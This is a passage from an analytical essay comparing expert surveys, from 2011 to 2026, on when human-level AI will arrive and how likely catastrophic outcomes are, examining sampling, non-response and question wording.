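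AI Impacts estimated the size of the effect from a collection of public predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median year in which human-level AI became more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts infers a bias of at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and of several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders. The samples are small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the other two groups.

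The same gaps would appear if AGI researchers knew more, and AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out. Wishful thinking and people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take would also produce them. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that anyone had the relevant expertise. On this view, asking AI researchers about human-level AI was like asking the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first passenger balloons, when people would land on the Moon.

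Forecasts that have come due can help distinguish bias from knowledge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on settled questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Moving the experts' dates later to correct for presumed optimism would therefore have made them less accurate. This is consistent with the idea that insiders know something. However, fast progress makes anyone inclined to predict early dates look accurate, whether or not they have good reasons, and 18 months is short compared with the nearly forty years between 2011 and 2050.

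### The forecasts in December 2026

The guests' answers about one event can already be scored. A month after the conference, IBM's computer Watson played two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, and won. The median guest had given Watson a 64.5% chance, with answers ranging from 30% to 90%. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1, so lower scores are better. The median forecast scores (1 − 0.645)² = 0.126. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and the most and least confident guests scored 0.01 and 0.49.

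So the group did better than chance on one question, but Cooke's method would need a whole set of such questions before giving anyone's answers more weight. The guest who gave Watson a 90% chance of winning assigned its victory three times the probability that the guest who said 30% did. That is modest evidence that the first guest knew more about quiz computers, and even weaker evidence that their predictions about 2050 were better.

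Guests also named milestones after which they would expect HLMI within five years. Half of the 24 answers in the report mentioned an animal or a child: a mouse, a rat, a dog, a monkey, a toddler, and a child of seven or eight. Many guests evidently imagined AI reaching the level of simpler minds before that of an adult human.

One guest's list of milestones included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. These systems have reached the milestone in proving theorems. But VentureBeat also points out that human researchers still set the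 agenda and supply the initial strategies, which is also part of what the best mathematicians do. If the 2026 results count as reaching the milestone, the guest should expect HLMI by 2031.

Another guest named "an AI that is a human level AI researcher". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast something more demanding, a superhuman AI researcher. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They base this largely on an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which they take to mean that, because of AI, progress at Anthropic is now about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

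Lifland and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would easily meet the 2011 definition of HLMI, and the median guest had given HLMI only a 10% chance by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gives a 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. The 2011 definition of HLMI is closer to full AGI, so Legg's timetable puts HLMI in the early 2030s, still well before 2050.

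These are forecasts too, and the argument about optimists applies to the people who made them at least as well as it does to FHI's guests. Such forecasts can also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

It may also be hard to say when HLMI has arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The 2011 form had a definition but no test, and people could argue for years over whether a machine can do "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

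The median guest gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050 and slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, so an undisputed arrival in 2030 would not prove that forecast wrong. The guest with the earliest date had given 50% to an arrival by 2030, so the arrival would favour that guest's view over the median by a little less than five to one. It would count only once against the group, because all 35 people were forecasting the same event. A late arrival would be even weaker evidence. If the chance rises steadily between the median dates for 50% and 90%, the guests left about a 30% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2100.

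## Later surveys and what they changed

Two questions from the 2011 form are still in use, one on the dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI and one with a five-step scale of outcomes. Müller and Bostrom reused both in 2012 and 2013, partly to compare results, and AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers versions of them since 2016.

### Three definitions of HLMI

| Survey | What counts as HLMI | Assumption behind the dates | Worst outcome on the scale |
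|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2011 | can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks" | no global catastrophe halts progress | "extremely bad/existential catastrophe" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | science continues "without major negative disruption" | "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
| AI Impacts, from 2016 | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | the same as Müller and Bostrom's | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" |

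Müller and Bostrom changed "human-level" to "high-level" because they thought the idea of a human level was elusive and put some people off. They also avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. Their definition includes physical work, unlike the 2011 one, but covers only "most" professions. They later thought they should have explained whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

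From 2016, AI Impacts used a much stricter definition, which required a machine to be both better and cheaper than human workers at every task. The 2011 definition had no cost requirement. According to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts made the change partly out of fear that earlier respondents had imagined a fairly low level of performance. A stricter definition should produce later dates, so a later median in 2016 need not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about progress.

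The wording of the worst outcome changed as well. Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. AI Impacts gave only extinction as an example. That is clearer to someone who has never read Bostrom, but it may have led some respondents not to count catastrophes that humanity survives.

### The same questions for four groups

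Müller and Bostrom's survey is a useful test of the objection that conference guests are unlike other researchers. They sent the same online form to about 550 people in four groups. Two groups had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The other two were members of the Greek association for AI and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field.

| Group | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
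|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| General AI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

The groups largely agreed about dates. People at the general AI conferences gave a median ten years earlier than the technical researchers did, as AI Impacts' argument about optimists would predict, but the median at the philosophy conference was only two years earlier. The conference groups' average estimates of the danger were two to four times as high as the technical researchers'. Almost all of that gap is in the worst category, since every group gave "on balance bad" a probability between 12% and 17%.

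This affects the survey's best-known result, that experts see about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Conference participants supplied 115 of the 170 responses. In each of the technical groups, the estimated chance was about one in five.

Selection is an obvious explanation for the gap, as people who worry about AI may be more likely to attend conferences where others discuss its risks. Enthusiasm for AI is a less likely explanation, because many people at the philosophy conference were sceptical of claims about easy progress and still gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 18%. Müller and Bostrom describe the groups as "theoretical" and "technical", but they also say that the vast majority of people at the general AI conferences did technical work.

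The conference participants also knew Müller and Bostrom, and may have been influenced by Bostrom's concerns. Or they may have thought harder about the danger, in which case their higher estimates could be the better ones. People who build AI for a living have a reason to believe that it is safe. Chance may also have contributed, since in a group of 26, one person who answers 100% instead of 0% raises the mean by almost four percentage points.

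Non-response could have distorted all four results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to answer, but only three did. Their dates gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though these three may not be representative of the 25 who still did not answer.

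### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that AI researchers outside Bostrom's circle expected superintelligence much later, so he ran his own poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the poll's single question to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for their long records in the field. It asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the 80 answers. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

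Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was still worried. He and Dafoe added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about the danger, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

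The two sets of dates are also compatible, as Dafoe and Russell argued. The most-cited authors gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years. Most people with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey. Respondents had to pick one answer, as in the polls of 1972 and 2006, so someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have ticked it too.

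Dafoe and Russell were right that a date is little guide to danger. Their figure is weak evidence, though, since it comes from 29 people and includes outcomes that are merely "on balance bad". Etzioni also had some reason to suspect the sample, but the groups differed more about the danger, which he had left out of his poll. In his response, Etzioni agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

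### A defined population

By then Dafoe had already helped with a better survey. In May and June 2016 he, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, and two others surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML. Both are leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded.

That is about half the response rate of FHI's 2011 survey, but anyone can look up who was in the surveyed population. The team could therefore compare respondents with non-respondents, which FHI never did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for a random sample of non-respondents, and had fewer citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's dates for HLMI, so these differences probably did little to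 bias the results. The comparison cannot rule out a difference in opinions, which academic web pages don't show.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and, with authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the later results and compare them with those of 2016:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do every job | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
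|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 9% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The conferences added in 2023 do not explain the larger shift, because researchers who had published at the two original conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's that year.

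The average probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes supports the sampling objection. It was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to those for Müller and Bostrom's technical groups (6% and 8%) and well below those for their conference groups (18% and 24%), while the 2022 figure falls in between. AI researchers as a whole seem to be less worried than FHI's guests were, though 38% of the 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

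The dates forecast in the 2023 survey are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems were already solving such problems in 2026.

### How wording changes the dates

AI Impacts also tested FHI's assumption that the question format would not affect the forecasts. Half of its respondents received the 2011 format, in which they gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. In 2016 the two formats produced inconsistent forecasts. People who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while people who were asked for its chance of arriving within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

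The effect was even larger in 2023, when respondents put the 50% date 17 years away in the 2011 format and 34 years away in the format that asks for probabilities. All of FHI's guests answered in the 2011 format, so their median of 2050 might have been a good deal later if Sandberg and Bostrom had asked for probabilities instead. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and AI Impacts combines the two.

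Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when machines would be able to do every job. In 2023 their 50% date for every job was 2116, almost 70 years after the date for HLMI. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. In 2016, the median probability respondents gave for 20 years ahead was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for the automation of all jobs.

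Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles that they overlook when they consider "every task" in the abstract. Whatever the cause, many researchers apparently have no settled forecast. A larger sample would make the average answer to one wording more precise, but it would not show which wording to trust.

### The dispute over who answers

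Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. Of those respondents, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85% would have agreed, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the figure depends on the people who did not answer.

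Some researchers who did not take part in the AI Impacts survey objected to it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He particularly objected to questions that told people to assume HLMI would be built. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that respondents would tend to be junior people and people keen to be heard, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

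Critics also pointed to funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has become preoccupied with dangers from AI. Grace answered that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction, and that her colleagues' views on it varied more than people thought.

Mitchell was right about junior people in 2016, when respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents. However, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Only about one in ten of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so few were enthusiasts. The invitation gave few clues about the subject and offered payment, which should have attracted some people with no strong views. 95% of respondents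 finished the survey, so hardly any gave up in protest. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is harder to answer, because someone who thinks HLMI will never exist has no good way to describe its consequences.

### Whom to ask about extinction

Among people who work on the dangers of AI, estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. They worked on long-term risks at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two other organisations, or had recently left OpenAI. One question asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a median estimate of 30% and a mean of about 40% (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk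 from AI" survey results*).

The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70%, while those from OpenAI had a median of 26%. Seventeen people did not name an employer, so more than five may have worked at MIRI. Bensinger warned that his employer and his known pessimism might have affected who replied and what they wrote.

A survey of a similar group nine months earlier had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Its organisers asked 135 researchers about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including war and deliberate misuse, and 75 responded. Because the question included these causes, the figures should have been higher than Bensinger's. One difference was that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. But even excluding MIRI staff and people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was 26%.

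The answer format may explain some of the rest. Bensinger asked respondents to fill in a number, while the earlier respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can make low answers seem normal.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments as well as estimates. This addressed one weakness of the 2008 survey, whose participants never had to defend their estimates. Grace and colleagues give each group's median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100: 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, 3% for the AI experts, 2% for the experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for the 15 specialists in existential risk in general.

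The last figure is almost the same as the 5% for superintelligent AI in the 2008 survey. Fourteen years of AI progress separate the two estimates, but the respondents were similar. The match may be a coincidence, because there were only 15 specialists and the uncertainty range around their median runs from 1.9% to 14%. But that range does not overlap with the superforecasters' range of 0.10% to 0.75%, so the gap between specialists and superforecasters is probably real.

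The tournament does not show which group was right. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that are settled within a few years, but they may know less about AI. Many of the tournament's experts came from effective altruism, so they may have shared a set of arguments as well as expertise. In related research with college graduates, the tournament's organisers found that estimates of existential risk from AI could differ almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Experts may be less easily swayed, but FHI's guests had no such examples to help them choose a figure like 0.05% or 5%.

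### Surveys since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, questions the same experts repeatedly. If their median moves, it should be mostly because they have changed their minds, whereas a difference between FHI's guests and a later sample may only mean that different people answered. Many of the panel's questions are about the next few years, so its organisers will be able to check who forecasts well, as Cooke's method requires. The panel still depends on people who are willing to keep answering.

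In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and letting them answer in their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Dietterich's objection does not apply to this survey, because respondents did not have to assume that HLMI would exist. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

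These results do not contradict those of AI Impacts. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about something more likely or more immediate. When AI Impacts asked about eleven possible problems in 2023, false information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation also ranked first when O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of harms. But their open question cannot show how many researchers think extinction is a serious possibility, because each person named only their greatest worry.

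O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations to people chosen at random from 165,226 who had recently published papers. That pool is far broader than the guest list of any conference, but they still call their method "purposive, convenience sampling" and expect some self-selection. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited, whereas 41% of guests returned FHI's form in 2011.
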